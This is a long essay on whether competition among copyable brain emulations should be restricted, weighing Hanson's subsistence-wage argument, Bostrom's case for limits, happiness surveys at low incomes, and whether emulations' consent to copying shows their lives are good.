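# The case against restricting competition among copyable minds

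## What problem would limits on copying solve, and what do the critics say?

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a particular person's mind as software. Engineers would scan a human brain in fine detail, model its parts and their connections, and run the model on a computer, where it would think and act as the scanned person would. Such a model is called an emulation (older texts say "upload", and the economist Robin Hanson says "em"). Since an emulation is software, anyone with the file and a spare computer could run another copy. The copy would start with the original's memories, skills and habits, and would lead a separate life from then on.

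Writers have argued since the 1990s about what copying would do to wages. If an employer can duplicate a trained worker in an afternoon, competition among the copies could push pay down to roughly what it costs to run them. Some writers conclude that society should restrict this competition, perhaps with a copy limit (a binding rule on how many copies anyone may make or run), a wage floor or a tax. Their opponents reply that restriction would be needless, wasteful or dangerous, though they disagree among themselves about how well the copies would live.

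### Emulation as it stands

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish emulation from simulation. Both match what a brain does, but an emulation does so by running the same internal causes. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the diarist's prose, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary omits, it would probably make something up, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. This difference is important for the economics because an employer who hires a copy wants all of a worker's competence, including what nobody wrote down.

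Nobody has emulated a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues put mouse and human work at the proof-of-concept stage. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* presented a complete wiring map of a male fruit fly's nervous system in September 2026, but even this map lacks the exact strength and timing of the connections. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) told readers who had seen videos of virtual flies at play, "We have not uploaded flies". A human emulation is probably a few decades away, according to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*.

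### Hanson's lawyer

Hanson published the wage argument in the magazine Extropy (1994). He assumed that computers would match the human brain's power before anyone learned to program human-level intelligence directly. A programmer who knows the language of an old program can move it to a new machine without understanding what it does. Hanson supposed that engineers with a good model of the brain's small parts could likewise reproduce a brain while knowing little about how the whole works. Human labour would then keep its value, since nothing else could do the same jobs. If designed AI came first, emulated workers would have to compete with it, and the argument would need restating.

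The example is a contract lawyer who is already an emulation. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She doesn't care whether there are more people like her, and she gives nothing up, since she keeps her job, her spouse and her paintings while the copy starts without them. Hanson thinks she might well agree if she expects the copy to find its life worth living. Because the copy can earn a lawyer's wages, that depends largely on whether those wages, plus the interest on any savings it starts with, would cover some minimum standard of living.

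The savings can be negative, because a lender can advance the price of the copy's hardware if lawyers earn well above her minimum. The copy can then repay the loan out of its wages and still be glad to exist. This differs from ordinary parenthood because a copy arrives trained and an investor can pay for it, while parents spend years and their own money raising a child before it earns anything.

Hanson then brings the lawyer's feelings about being copied back into the argument. She may like the company of copies and dislike the competition for legal work. Either way, she has a reservation wage, the lowest expected income at which she will agree to be copied. As long as pay is above that wage, she will accept each new copy for the same reason she accepted the first, and so will her copies. They stop when pay has fallen to the reservation wage.

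Hanson grants that most emulations might refuse, but this changes little because a few willing ones can fill the whole market. Lawyers' pay, for example, falls to around the lowest wage that any capable emulated lawyer will accept. Many lawyers who hold out for more lose their jobs even as the total number of lawyers rises, and copies of one woman may make up a large share of the profession. Hanson adds in a note that there must be enough willing emulations that they cannot effectively conspire to keep their wages high.

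He expected obstacles. Early emulations would have crude bodies or none, so programmers would lose work sooner than janitors. Most jobs take time to learn, largely by watching colleagues, and a family of near-identical minds might do badly in trades where originality matters. But the lack of a trained emulation would not protect a trade's workers for long. If the trade paid enough above an emulation's minimum to cover the cost of training, investors would fund copies to learn it.

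Wages could stop falling for two reasons. One is what Hanson calls a "values" limit, where almost no capable emulation thinks further copies are worth making at the going wage. The other is a "subsistence" limit, where a copy on any lower income would become so much less productive that it could not earn even that income. Hanson thought that few people today who would make productive emulations would be willing to work at subsistence, but that this reluctance would not last because those who were willing would leave many more copies.

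In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects almost all wages for minds scanned from humans to lie within a factor of about four of the cost of renting the hardware that runs them and its utilities. He expects this once about a thousand scanned humans compete for jobs and engineers have about a thousand useful adjustments to apply to the resulting minds.

### An invented example

The arithmetic is easier to see with made-up figures. Suppose that 1,000 lawyers each earn $100,000 a year, and that demand for their work has a constant elasticity of 2, so that a 1 per cent fall in price brings roughly a 2 per cent rise in the amount of work that clients buy. The number of lawyers whom clients will employ at a wage *w* is then

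1,000 × (100,000 / *w*)².

Now several emulated lawyers appear who will work for as little as $2,000, including what they need for loan repayments. Pay falls fiftyfold, to $2,000. The number of lawyers rises by a factor of 2,500 (fifty squared), to 2.5 million, so the total wage bill rises fiftyfold, from $100 million to $5 billion.

The wage bill depends heavily on the elasticity of demand. With an elasticity of one half, only about 7,100 lawyers would work after the same fall in pay, and the wage bill would shrink to about $14 million. Pay would be $2,000 in either case, because it is set by the lowest wage any emulation will accept, while demand from clients determines the number of copies.

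A monopoly would not restore the old salary either. Suppose the elasticity is 2 again, only one emulation is willing to be copied, and her copies act together to maximize their total income above their reservation wages. They would do best by charging $4,000 each and stopping at 625,000 copies. Their wage would be twice the competitive wage but still a twenty-fifth of the old one. On these figures, Hanson's condition about conspiracy affects the final wage much less than one might have guessed, though a smaller elasticity would give a monopolist more power.

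The example leaves out a lot. The elasticity of demand is unlikely to stay constant as the price falls fiftyfold, and clients' incomes would change if the same thing were happening in every other trade.

### Three thresholds

Much of the dispute is about how three levels of income rank from lowest to highest. The subsistence level is the lowest income at which a copy can pay for its hardware and stay productive. The reservation wage is the lowest expected income at which an emulation will agree to be copied. The neutral level is the income at which a life is neither good nor bad for the one who lives it.

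Unrestricted copying drives pay down to the subsistence level or to the lowest wage any capable emulation would accept, whichever is higher. On this simple picture, the copies' lives are therefore bad only if that pay is below the neutral level.

Suppose the subsistence level in the lawyer example is $1,500 and the reservation wage is still $2,000. If the neutral level is $1,000, every copy that can support itself has a life worth living, so it hardly matters how eager anyone is to be copied. If the neutral level is $1,800, the copies' lives are slightly better than neutral, but only because the lawyers won't be copied for less than $2,000. One capable newcomer willing to be copied at $1,600 would bring pay down to that level and put the whole profession below neutral. If the neutral level is $3,000, the market would have produced 2.5 million bad lives from the start.

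Hanson's example of the lawyer is reassuring because it assumes that her reservation wage, the lowest wage at which she would agree to be copied, is the wage at which she expects a copy's life to become worth living. Her reservation wage could differ from the true neutral level, the income at which a life becomes worth living, if she judges badly or does not much care how the copy fares. The model is also crude because it treats income as the only thing that determines how good a life is and gives everyone the same neutral level. Still, it shows that anyone who thinks restriction is unnecessary has to believe either that the neutral level is low or that emulations will refuse to be copied into lives below it.

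### From one profession to a whole economy

When the same thing happens in every trade, the result is a Malthusian state, in which population grows until average income falls to near the subsistence level. It is named after the economist Thomas Robert Malthus (1766–1834), who argued that higher wages would lead workers to raise more children, whose labour would push wages back down. He seems to have been wrong, since incomes have risen for two centuries.

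Average income rises only while output grows faster than population. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) attributes the modern rise in income to two things that slow population growth. People do not want as many children as they could support, and children take a long time to bear and raise. Copying would remove the delay immediately, since a copy needs no childhood, and Bostrom thinks a population of emulations could double in days or less. The preference for fewer children would also stop slowing growth as emulations that like being copied came to outnumber the rest.

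Fast economic growth would not be enough to protect average income from unchecked copying. If output doubled every four weeks and the population every week, income per head would fall to an eighth of its starting level in the first four weeks. Bostrom notes that settling space would not help for long either, because even expansion at the speed of light adds resources polynomially, while copying without limits increases the population exponentially. He also rules out guaranteeing every emulation an income without limiting copying, because exponential population growth would bankrupt the scheme very quickly.

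### Two complaints

People who find this prospect alarming may worry that the copies would be poor, or that selection would change what the copies are. People often conflate these worries.

In the lawyer example, the complaint about poverty applies as soon as pay reaches $2,000, even if every copy is still exactly the woman who agreed to be copied. The complaint about selection concerns who fills the profession after many rounds of copying, and most of the material for it comes from Hanson's own account in Extropy. As wages fall, he writes, copying favours capable people who will work for little and who value life even when it is hard. Investors would speed this up by seeking out such people to lend to. In the long run he expects emulations to lose their taste for any comfort or pastime that does not raise their output enough to justify it. Bostrom calls agents that still have consciousness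 and such pastimes "eudaemonic". He fears value erosion, the gradual loss through selection of the traits and experiences that make lives worth having. One of his two scenarios ends in joyless work and the other in minds with no experience at all.

Neither complaint implies the other. Bostrom's mindless economy could be enormously rich but have nobody in it to enjoy the wealth. A policy that fixed one problem would also not always fix the other. A wage floor of $50,000 would leave the invented profession with 4,000 well-paid lawyers, but employers would still choose which minds to copy, presumably those that worked hardest for the money. An equal quota of copies per person would slow selection much more directly.

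The complaint about poverty and the worry about value erosion can even conflict. If selection produced minds that were truly content on $1,600, the neutral level would fall and the complaint about poverty would lose its force, but someone worried about value erosion might see that contentment as a symptom of it.

### What the advocates of restriction want

Bostrom is the main advocate of limits among these writers, but his case is conditional. He argues that we have no good reason to be confident that free competition won't end badly, and that if it is heading that way, only deliberate control of the conditions of reproduction could prevent it. He thinks a ban on the most competitive kinds of mind would be crude and wasteful, because they would do much useful work. He would rather tax them, subsidise the kinds whose lives have value, and ban only the most dangerous types. These policies would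 have to apply everywhere, since a territory that taxed its most productive minds would lose ground to one that did not. He therefore calls for a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level.

A commenter on *Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group post about Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*, proposes a milder scheme, which would give votes and a basic income to each family of copies instead of to each copy. A family that multiplied would have to divide the same income among more members, so those who chose to copy would bear the cost. Members who had grown different enough could start their own family, within a yearly quota tied to economic growth. Other commenters objected that somebody would still have to enforce the rules and protect frugal families from more aggressive ones, which would again require a singleton.

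### The four replies

The replies to all this amount to four claims.

The boldest objection is that there is no harm to prevent, because lives on such wages could still be good. Hanson comes close to this in both works. In 1994 he argued that emulations who copy themselves heavily show by their choice that they prefer many poorer copies to one richer one, as parents accept the expense of children. In *The Age of Em* he adds that poor emulations need not suffer hunger or pain, and the book's publicity includes the line, "To most ems, it seems good to be an em." This directly answers the complaint about poverty, but it is a much weaker answer to the complaint about selection, since minds that had lost something important might report the same satisfaction.

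A more modest claim is that although the copies would be worse off than people in a restricted world, their number makes up for it. This claim fits most naturally with the total view, on which one population is better than another if its sum of welfare is greater. Hanson raises the point without committing to that theory. In a passage that *Superintelligence 18* quotes, he notes that people who would fight to prevent an age of emulations may be rejecting one with far more inhabitants who think their lives worth living. A commenter in the thread, apparently Hanson himself, argues more sharply that universal abundance requires strict limits on population, so it means abundance for those who already exist and the worst possible poverty for those who do not yet.

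A copy limit would also give up some economic growth, and how much depends on the rule. Hanson argued in Extropy that free copying would raise total wealth even as wages fell, and could therefore make almost everyone better off, including ordinary humans, provided they owned shares in the firms lending to emulations. By 2016 he was forecasting an economy that doubles every few weeks. He thought an economy that taxed copies would grow more slowly than a free one but faster than one with no emulations.

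The remaining claim is that limits on copying would do more harm than the problem they are meant to solve. In 1994 Hanson argued mainly that prohibition would fail. Without a world government or strong treaties, some country would go ahead anyway, and even with them, people might copy in secret behind encryption. He also argued that because hardware would keep getting cheaper, delay would make the eventual change more sudden and give the first few emulations a larger share of the work. Hanson later wrote that effective limits on copying would need strong global coordination and strong surveillance, which he considered hard to manage. Bostrom agrees that limits would require coordination and surveillance on that scale, but thinks they would be worth setting up if the alternative is bad enough.

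Few writers hold all four claims, or need to. Someone who is sure the copies would live well needs the argument that their numbers outweigh their misery only as a fallback. Someone who fears a global authority able to count every running mind may still share all of Bostrom's worries about what competition would do to those minds. But an advocate of a strict global copy limit has to answer all four claims, at least well enough that the limit's remaining drawbacks do not outweigh the harm it would prevent.

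Attributing each claim to Hanson makes him look more partisan than he is. Much of his work is prediction. *The Age of Em* usually assumes competitive markets with little regulation because that makes the analysis tractable, so the absence of copy limits from its world is an assumption, not evidence that limits would be unwise. He calls the picture troubling, and he cannot confidently say that readers are wrong if they study it closely and still want to disown such descendants: "My job, first and foremost, is to help you see them clearly."

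Hanson's 1994 article is less detached and includes advice, such as speeding up the technology. He concedes that if voters insist on action, politicians should tax emulations and their copies instead of banning them. Bostrom also prefers taxes to bans, but he wants them to change which kinds of mind prosper, while Hanson wants the money to go to people whose wages have collapsed. In a note, Hanson acknowledges that his plan would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich if each copy is counted separately.

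## How poor would an emulation on subsistence wages be?

Very low incomes hurt humans largely because they can't afford enough food, heating or medical care, and an emulation has no body that needs these things. This is Hanson's main reason for thinking that subsistence wages could buy a decent life. The economist Bryan Caplan quotes the relevant passages of *The Age of Em* in a hostile review for Econlib (2016). In them, Hanson grants that poor emulations would spend much of their time working, but says they need not be hungry, exhausted, dirty, sick or in pain. Because of automation, most of their jobs would be at least modestly challenging. They could have excellent entertainment in their time off and a comfortable retirement once they could no longer compete. Since nearly all of them would be poor, poverty would not lower their status as it does in a rich society.

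Hanson adds that almost all humans lived on incomes near subsistence until a few hundred years ago, and that about a billion still do. Caplan replies that this would not reassure any middle-class parent whose child faced such an income. He is right that the comparison proves little by itself, since a condition can be both common and bad. But anyone who thinks that a life at subsistence must be bad has to take a grim view of most of human history. And if a medieval peasant's life was worth living in spite of hunger and disease, the same life without them would be better still. This supports Hanson's case only if emulations would keep whatever made the peasant's life worth living.

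### What comfort costs

Hanson's chapter summaries for the book describe leisure spent in virtual realities of "spectacular comfort, beauty, and artistry", but they don't estimate what these would cost. A likely argument that they would be cheap is that a computer only has to draw what one viewer can sense, and can leave the rest of a house undrawn until the viewer opens a door. A palace therefore takes about as much computing to draw as a shed. Running the viewer probably takes far more, because the computer has to simulate tens of billions of neurons.

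Suppose an emulation's hardware cost $1,500 a year and simulating its surroundings took a thousandth of that, or $1.50. If the true share were twenty times higher, the surroundings would still cost only $30 a year. These figures are invented, and convincing touch and smell may cost much more than convincing sights. Still, the assumed share would have to be too low by a very large factor before the surroundings became a serious expense.

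An emulation could have a ballroom for almost nothing, but somebody would have to pay for the hardware to run each guest. Hanson expects that intelligent artificial characters would usually be prohibitively expensive, presumably because a character who can hold a real conversation needs something close to a mind.

Emulations could lose their comforts even if those comforts were cheap. In the *Superintelligence 18* thread, one commenter, replying to another who is apparently Hanson, argued that comforts would survive only if they did not distract anyone from work. Otherwise, emulations who cared about comforts would lose out to indifferent ones who put all their attention into the job. The commenter who is apparently Hanson agreed that the surroundings must not be too distracting, but thought they could still be luxurious.

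One can accept both points. A quiet, handsome office takes up no attention, so employers gain nothing by making it ugly. A copy on subsistence wages has to stay productive, so its pay also covers any rest or pleasantness that adds more to output than it costs. An employer who saved $1.50 on scenery and got a lawyer who worked 2 per cent more slowly would have made a bad bargain. Whether competition would also select for minds that no longer notice the office is a separate question.

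A third commenter pointed out that luxurious surroundings can give only so much pleasure. This seems to me the more damaging remark, because it means a free palace cannot make up for unlimited drudgery.

Caplan objects that an emulation's owners could use hunger and pain as threats, and would have to carry out some of them to be believed. Hanson had argued that employers in advanced industries hardly ever inflict pain, which suggests that it does not motivate skilled workers well. Caplan answers that employers avoid it because free workers would quit, and that Stalin frightened even his nuclear scientists into working hard. The disagreement is mostly about whether copies could leave, which depends more on law than on wages. Hanson expects more punishment at work than there is today, but he also thinks low wages would remove most of the profit from owning slaves, since an owner gains only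 what a slave produces beyond the cost of running it.

### What stays scarce

An emulation needs hardware whenever it runs, so an hour of leisure in a virtual palace costs as much as an hour of work but earns nothing.

Suppose that running an emulation costs $1 for each hour it experiences, so a full day, including sleep, costs $24. If work pays $2 an hour, the emulation has to work 12 hours a day to cover its costs, which is the working day Hanson suggests. At $4 an hour, about the top of the range he forecasts for almost all wages, it can stop after 6 hours. At $1.50 it has to work 16 hours, and if it sleeps for the other 8 it has no free time. A wage cut from $2 to $1.50 would therefore take away all of its leisure, though its surroundings would stay just as beautiful.

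Even the $2 wage would be hard to maintain, because some copies need no rest. Hanson expects most work to be done by "spurs", copies made at the start of a working day and ended or retired when it is over. Many of their tasks would take about an hour. Using a spur cuts costs by a factor of two or three, but what it learns is usually lost. For jobs where today's work does not depend on yesterday's, employers would prefer spurs to workers who have to pay for their own sleep.

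In a review of *The Age of Em*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2016) describes an emulation that spends every day on holiday. Each morning its employer makes a thousand copies of it, works them for 24 hours and deletes them. Every copy remembers a life of constant holidays, but at any moment 99.9 per cent of the minds in the scheme are at work. This may seem a pleasant life with some forgotten shifts if the emulation and its copies are thought of as one person, but if welfare is added up hour by hour, almost all the hours are work, so the value of the arrangement depends on how good the work is.

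Speed, like time, is scarce because it takes computing. Running twice as fast takes about twice as much, as AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains. An emulation can save money by slowing down, but it then loses touch with friends who still run at the old speed. Hanson expects working emulations typically to run at about a thousand times human speed, with popular speeds roughly a factor of eight apart. Dropping to the next speed down would cut an emulation's computing bill by seven-eighths, but its old colleagues would seem to talk eight times as fast as before.

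A poor emulation could also retire by slowing down. In Alexander's example, running at normal speed costs $100 a year and the emulation has saved $10. At a thousandth of normal speed it needs 10 cents a year, which is what its savings earn at 1 per cent interest. It can continue indefinitely, though it experiences only about a week every twenty years. The example leaves out the cost of memory, which AI Impacts notes is about the same for a slow mind as for a fast one, so the total cost could not fall a thousandfold.

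A slow retirement might also feel short, because Hanson guesses that the age of emulations might last only a year or two. In two years, a retiree running at a thousandth of human speed would experience about 18 hours. A retiree running at ordinary human speed would experience the full two years, and its computing would still cost only a thousandth as much as a typical worker's. What happened to retirees after that would depend on whether their savings kept earning interest in the next era.

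A copy on subsistence wages has almost no savings, so if it loses its job it can very quickly lose the means to keep running. Hanson thinks emulations could afford to save a backup at least every five minutes of experienced time, so an accident need not destroy everything a person was. In a passage quoted in Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, he writes that deleting a copy made a few hours ago would usually be "a rather small loss", to which the reviewer responds, "Really?" Even when a backup survives, it experiences nothing until somebody pays to run it.

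### People who live on very little

Surveys of living people are the best evidence on how good a life can be at a very low income. The most widely cited figures come from the Gallup World Poll, whose interviewers ask people to place themselves on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best. In 2022, no country with a GDP below $4,500 per person averaged more than 5.5, and only countries above $40,000 averaged more than 7. A tenfold rise in income is associated with about 1.2 extra steps, according to Galbraith, Barrington-Leigh and colleagues (2024), in *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes*.

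Galbraith and colleagues compared these national averages with 2,966 interviews at 19 sites in 18 countries. The interviewees lived mainly from farming, herding, fishing or foraging, and many were Indigenous. They were asked how satisfied they were with their lives, all things considered, on a scale from 0 to 10. The average answer was 6.8, although estimated cash income was below $1,000 per person at most sites. Site averages ranged from 5.1 among farmers in Chiredzi, Zimbabwe, to 8.6 among farmers in the western highlands of Guatemala, as high as the averages in the richest countries.

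Some of the gap comes from how the question is worded. People tend to give higher scores when asked how satisfied they are than when asked to place themselves on the ladder, especially in poor countries. The World Values Survey asks about satisfaction, and Galbraith and colleagues found no significant relation between a country's income and its average score in the latest round. Perhaps a ladder with "the best possible life" at the top makes people think of money.

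Other studies are less positive. *Happy just because*, a study of three Indigenous societies, found satisfaction only slightly above neutral and warned that Western ideas of happiness may not translate well. Our World in Data's *What do poor people think about poverty?* (2017) concluded from survey data that people living in poverty do not romanticize it.

In the argument about emulations, I worry most about the income figures. Galbraith and colleagues estimated cash income from the market value of goods such as motorbikes and cooking pots, and left out livestock and homemade canoes. They cite an earlier study of 33 similar communities in the tropics, where cash income from wages and business averaged $505 per adult. Counting crops, livestock and forest products raised the figure to $1,852. The villagers had little money, but land, forests or fishing grounds fed them, whereas an emulation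 at subsistence would have to rent everything that keeps it running.

Household wealth also explained only about 5 per cent of the variation in satisfaction between individuals, while a model that included both wealth and village explained about 35 per cent. The analysis does not show which features of a village matter, but Galbraith and colleagues suggest family, trust and contact with nature. Barrington-Leigh told McGill University that people's relations with others and with living things are "enormously powerful determinants" of how they see their lives.

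### Which score is neutral?

A satisfaction score of 6.8 indicates a life worth living only if the neutral point is lower. *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (Dupret and Plant, 2026) collects eight survey estimates of that point, which range from 0.56 to 6.05 and average 2.82. Six of the eight come from samples of fewer than 130 people.

The answer depends heavily on how the question is worded. In one British pilot survey, people put the point where life stops being worth living at 1.26, but the point between satisfied and dissatisfied at 5.30. The estimate of 0.56 comes from 70 people in Ghana and Kenya who were asked when life becomes worse than dying.

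Dupret and Plant object that a neutral point of 5 implies that extending the lives of a great many people alive today would be bad, while a neutral point of 0 implies that no life could be bad, even one of constant agony. They also doubt that one number fits every theory of welfare. If welfare is happiness, the middle of a happiness scale is a natural neutral point. If it is satisfaction with one's life, perhaps people should decide for themselves where neutral lies.

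The neutral level in this debate is an income, so the score has to be converted into money, which adds a great deal of uncertainty. The line that Galbraith and colleagues fitted to the Gallup averages puts a score of 2 at about $30 a year, a score of 2.82 at about $150 and a score of 5 at $10,000. The line they fitted to their own sites puts even a score of 5 at only about $2. The lowest of these figures are far outside the data and nobody should take them literally, but they make it hard to claim that surveys have located the neutral level for humans, let alone for emulations.

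### Trading years of life for money

Economists can avoid satisfaction scales by asking people what they would give up to live longer. *For Shorter or Poorer* (Decerf, Sterck and Hoy, 2026) asked nearly 20,000 people in seven countries, including Nigeria, India and the United States, to make such a choice. Respondents imagined that they had a painless disease that would kill them in 4, 10 or 20 years. A drug would give them between 1 and 40 more years, but paying for it would keep their household below the national poverty line for the rest of their lives.

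Decerf and colleagues used the answers to estimate θ (theta), the share of a year's welfare that someone loses by becoming poor:

θ = (*u*(not poor) − *u*(poor)) / (*u*(not poor) − *u*(dead)),

where *u* is the welfare of a year in each condition. If θ is 0, poverty does no harm. If it is 1, a year in poverty is worth no more than a year of being dead. Someone who would rather have 10 years at their present income than 20 years in poverty has a θ of at least one half, provided they value later years as much as earlier ones.

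Decerf and colleagues think poverty plausibly removes between 50 and 100 per cent of the value of a comfortable year of life, and they use 75 per cent as their central value. On that figure, losing a year of life is as bad as spending 1.33 years in poverty. The median respondent's figure was higher, at 95 per cent without discounting. The share of respondents with no interest in the drug rose from 8 per cent when it was free to 53 per cent when it meant living in poverty.

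The study cannot show whether life in poverty is above or below the neutral level, because Decerf and colleagues assume that a year in poverty is never worse than being dead. They assigned a θ of exactly 1 to respondents who said that life in poverty was not worth living and who never accepted the drug on those terms. They defend the assumption by arguing that policy can hardly treat a poor person's death as a social improvement. That is reasonable for their purpose, but it rules out the possibility that life in poverty is below neutral, which is at issue here.

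The answers are also hard to reconcile with what the villagers said. The poverty line for the American respondents was $16,800 a year, many times the cash income at most of the village sites, yet the typical American thought life below it was barely better than death. This may be partly because most respondents were not poor and were imagining becoming poor along with their families. Richer respondents were less willing to accept poverty for extra years, and Nigerians, who had the lowest average income of the seven countries, were the most willing. The villagers had mostly lived among people as poor as themselves and may have adapted to poverty.

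If comparison and adaptation explain the difference, that supports Hanson's point that poverty hurts less when everyone is poor. However, a new copy has its original's memories, and Hanson expects the first scans to come from people at the peak of their careers, so the first copies might well remember being rich. They would have fallen into poverty much as the respondents imagined, and the villagers would be a better guide to later generations.

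### How much carries over to emulations

The surveys combine several harms that would not all occur together in an emulation's life. Human poverty brings hunger, untreated illness and hard physical labour, and Hanson has a good case that emulations could avoid nearly all of these. To that extent, the surveys make emulations' prospects look too bleak. But they also reflect the lives of people who have goods that emulations might lack. A villager can sit with her family in the evening without paying rent for the hour, and when she stops working she still has a body, a home and usually some relatives nearby.

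Emulations would not have to be lonely. Hanson expects that productive ones would tend to be married and that many would socialise within their work teams. But they would lack time. For example, a spur that exists for an hour's task may remember a happy marriage but never spend an evening with its spouse.

I think Hanson is right that an emulation on subsistence wages need not be poor in the way a starving peasant is. But the evidence supports little beyond that, because we can't learn much from people's satisfaction on low incomes about someone who works in comfort for nearly every waking hour. A closer human comparison might be a well-fed surgeon or programmer with an absorbing job and no holidays. Many people would call that a good life for a while, particularly if they could quit.

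Bostrom leaves it open whether emulations would enjoy working all the time. According to the summary in *Superintelligence 18*, he considers how people feel about work now, whether happiness makes them work harder, and the absence of injuries and other sources of misery today. A copy with almost no money might live well above the neutral level if its work were interesting. Free scenery would not help much if the work were tedious, since the copy would rarely have time to look at it.

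## Does an emulation's willingness to live and be copied show that its life is good?

Surveys of living people can't show where an emulation's neutral level lies, but the emulations' own choices might. Hanson's lawyer knows better than any economist what life she could bear. If she agrees to be copied at a given wage, and the copy wants to go on living, perhaps outsiders don't need to work out the neutral level.

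Set out in premises, the argument is:

1. An original agrees to a copy only if she expects the copy to value its life.
2. The copy, once it is running, prefers to go on living.
3. A life that someone accepted in advance and wants to continue is worth living.

It follows that the copies' lives are worth living. In terms of the three thresholds, the claim is that the reservation wage is never below the neutral level, so competition can't push pay below that level either.

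*If Uploads Come First*, Hanson's 1994 Extropy article, comes close to the first premise in its account of how the lawyer decides. Hanson later expected that emulations would usually have a right to suicide, which fits the second premise because those that kept living would then do so by choice. The third premise seems implicit in his chapter summaries for *The Age of Em*, where he judges the emulation world partly by how many creatures find their lives worth living.

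Consent is a stronger defence of copying people than of having children, who never agreed to be born. A copy remembers agreeing to be copied, because until the moment of copying it was the person who agreed.

### Armstrong's objection

The mathematician Stuart Armstrong was not reassured, and wrote on the forum LessWrong about uploads that would be unhappy but still love life. Hanson replied in the comments that Armstrong seemed to think the typical human life in history had not been worth living. If so, Hanson suggested, Armstrong must see people like himself as a rare exception, and would mostly want to stop change so that such people stayed dominant.

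Armstrong answered that he would have preferred those past lives to be better, not more numerous. He also denied wanting to preserve his own kind. He would gladly accept a world without mathematicians, academics or any copy of himself if that avoided a Malthusian one. He expected a Malthusian world to contain little individual choice, a lot of death and possibly a lot of pain.

When another commenter pressed Hanson to compare his scenario with life now, he said it would add trillions of emulations with lives worth living to the billions of humans who would exist anyway, and that this sounded good to him.

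Neither man really answered the other. Someone can prefer better lives to more lives and still think that every medieval peasant was lucky to be born, so Armstrong's preference doesn't show where he would put the neutral level. Hanson's reply assumes that the emulations' lives would be worth living, which is the point that needs an argument.

In the same discussion, someone suggested that Armstrong must consider his life worth living because he was still alive. A translator with a husband, a cat and a holiday to look forward to doubted that this was enough evidence. The translator did not want to die, but could not tell whether the good in more than half a century of life outweighed the bad. If anyone had proposed creating a second person to live the same life, the translator would have asked why on earth they wanted to. Another commenter knew several people who did not think their own lives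 worth living but stayed alive to improve the world.

These cases weaken the second premise. People go on living partly out of attachment, duty or fear of dying, and none of these shows that the life was worth starting. The first premise is more promising because the original has to decide whether a life should start. Whether it holds depends on who decides and how.

### Who agrees to be copied?

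If a person picked at random agrees to be copied, that is good evidence that the copy's life would be good. Suppose nine people in ten would agree if the life were good, and only one in a hundred if it were bad. A yes from a random person then multiplies the odds that the life is good by 90.

But a lender does not pick at random. Suppose she offers the contract to 1,000 people and funds copies of whoever accepts. If the life is bad, and people decide independently, the chance that at least one of them accepts is

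1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.996 per cent.

Somebody is practically certain to agree to be copied whether the life is good or bad. One willing person can fill a whole profession with willing copies, so their willingness would be almost no evidence that the life is good.

The number of people who refused would still be informative. If 900 of the 1,000 accepted, the life is probably good, and if 10 did, it is probably bad. A LessWrong commenter, apparently Hanson, argued that if a large fraction of people would allow low-wage copies, it takes little selection to find them. That is a fair defence of the early market, but the share of people who would accept the pay shrinks as the pay falls. Since Hanson thought that few people today would work at subsistence, the mature market seems much closer to the case where 10 accept.

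In his Econlib review, Bryan Caplan guesses that most emulations would be copies of the most "robot-like" humans, "humble workaholics with minimal personal life" who serve their employers without complaint. He was mainly attacking Hanson's method, which often infers what emulations would do from what humans typically do. Caplan finds the prospect of docile emulations comforting, because they would pose no serious threat to mankind. But it weakens the consent argument, because the consent of someone who would agree to work for almost any employer is little evidence that their life is good.

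Hanson, however, compares emulations to people who are not known for being meek. In a further exchange with Caplan for Econlib (2016), he says the best analogy for emulations is the few hundred most productive people in the world today. In a talk about the book, he compares the typical emulation to a Nobel Prize winner, an Olympic gold medallist or a head of state.

The two descriptions may be compatible, though. In the 1994 article, Hanson expected investors to look for the few capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values", because they would be the most likely to repay their loans. Among millions of candidates, a lender could probably find someone both brilliant and pliable.

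### Wanting and liking

Even an honest, typical person might want a life she would not enjoy. Wanting and enjoying usually go together, but they depend on partly separate brain systems, and researchers can alter one without the other.

Peciña, Cagniard and colleagues (2003), in *Hyperdopaminergic Mutant Mice Have Higher "Wanting" But Not "Liking" for Sweet Rewards*, studied mice with a mutation that raises dopamine, a chemical messenger, by about 70 per cent in the spaces between brain cells. When the mice ran along a runway to reach something sweet, the mutants left the start box sooner than ordinary mice, learned the task in fewer trials, paused less and were harder to distract. To measure enjoyment, the researchers gave the mice sugar solution and watched for the mouth movements that pleasant tastes produce. The mutants made no more of these movements than ordinary mice.

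The mutants worked harder than ordinary mice for sugar that both seem to have enjoyed equally, so anyone who had judged the mutants' enjoyment from their effort would have overestimated it. The study is limited as evidence about emulations, because it does not show that an animal will work eagerly for something it dislikes, and mouth movements are an indirect measure of pleasure. But if engineers learn to adjust emulated minds, as Hanson expects, an adjustment of this kind would be an obvious one to try, since employers would want emulations that work harder for the same pleasure.

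People also say they would choose things that they expect to make them less happy. In a 2015 post for Econlib, Caplan discusses survey research in which respondents expected to pick money over sleep, leisure, friends and family even though they thought this would make them less happy. Respondents who would choose to be born in 1990 but thought they would be happier born in 1950 outnumbered those who gave the opposite answers. Caplan suspects that social pressure distorts what people say about their choices more than what they say about their feelings. Or they may care about things besides happiness, in which case the choices might be sensible. Either way, a person's choice of a life is an unreliable guide to how happy she would be in it.

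For emulations, this difference matters most in work. Hanson has defended workaholic lives based on his acquaintance with quite a few workaholics, many of them engineers. He grants that they spend less time on stories, idle conversation and play, but he judges that their lives are usually at least half as worth living as average lives, and often far more so. If average lives are good, even the low end of his range is well above neutral. He also thinks productive people are happier.

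Research on workaholism suggests that his acquaintances may have been a mixed group. Spence and Robbins (1992), as described in a working paper quoted in *The Psychology of Workaholism* (2007), classified people by whether they feel driven to work and whether they enjoy it. Work enthusiasts enjoy their work without feeling driven, enthusiastic workaholics are driven and enjoy it, and plain workaholics are driven but enjoy it little. Fortune (2015) draws a similar contrast between enthusiasts, who work because they want to, and addicts, who work because they feel they have to. Some people also work long hours to escape an unhappy home.

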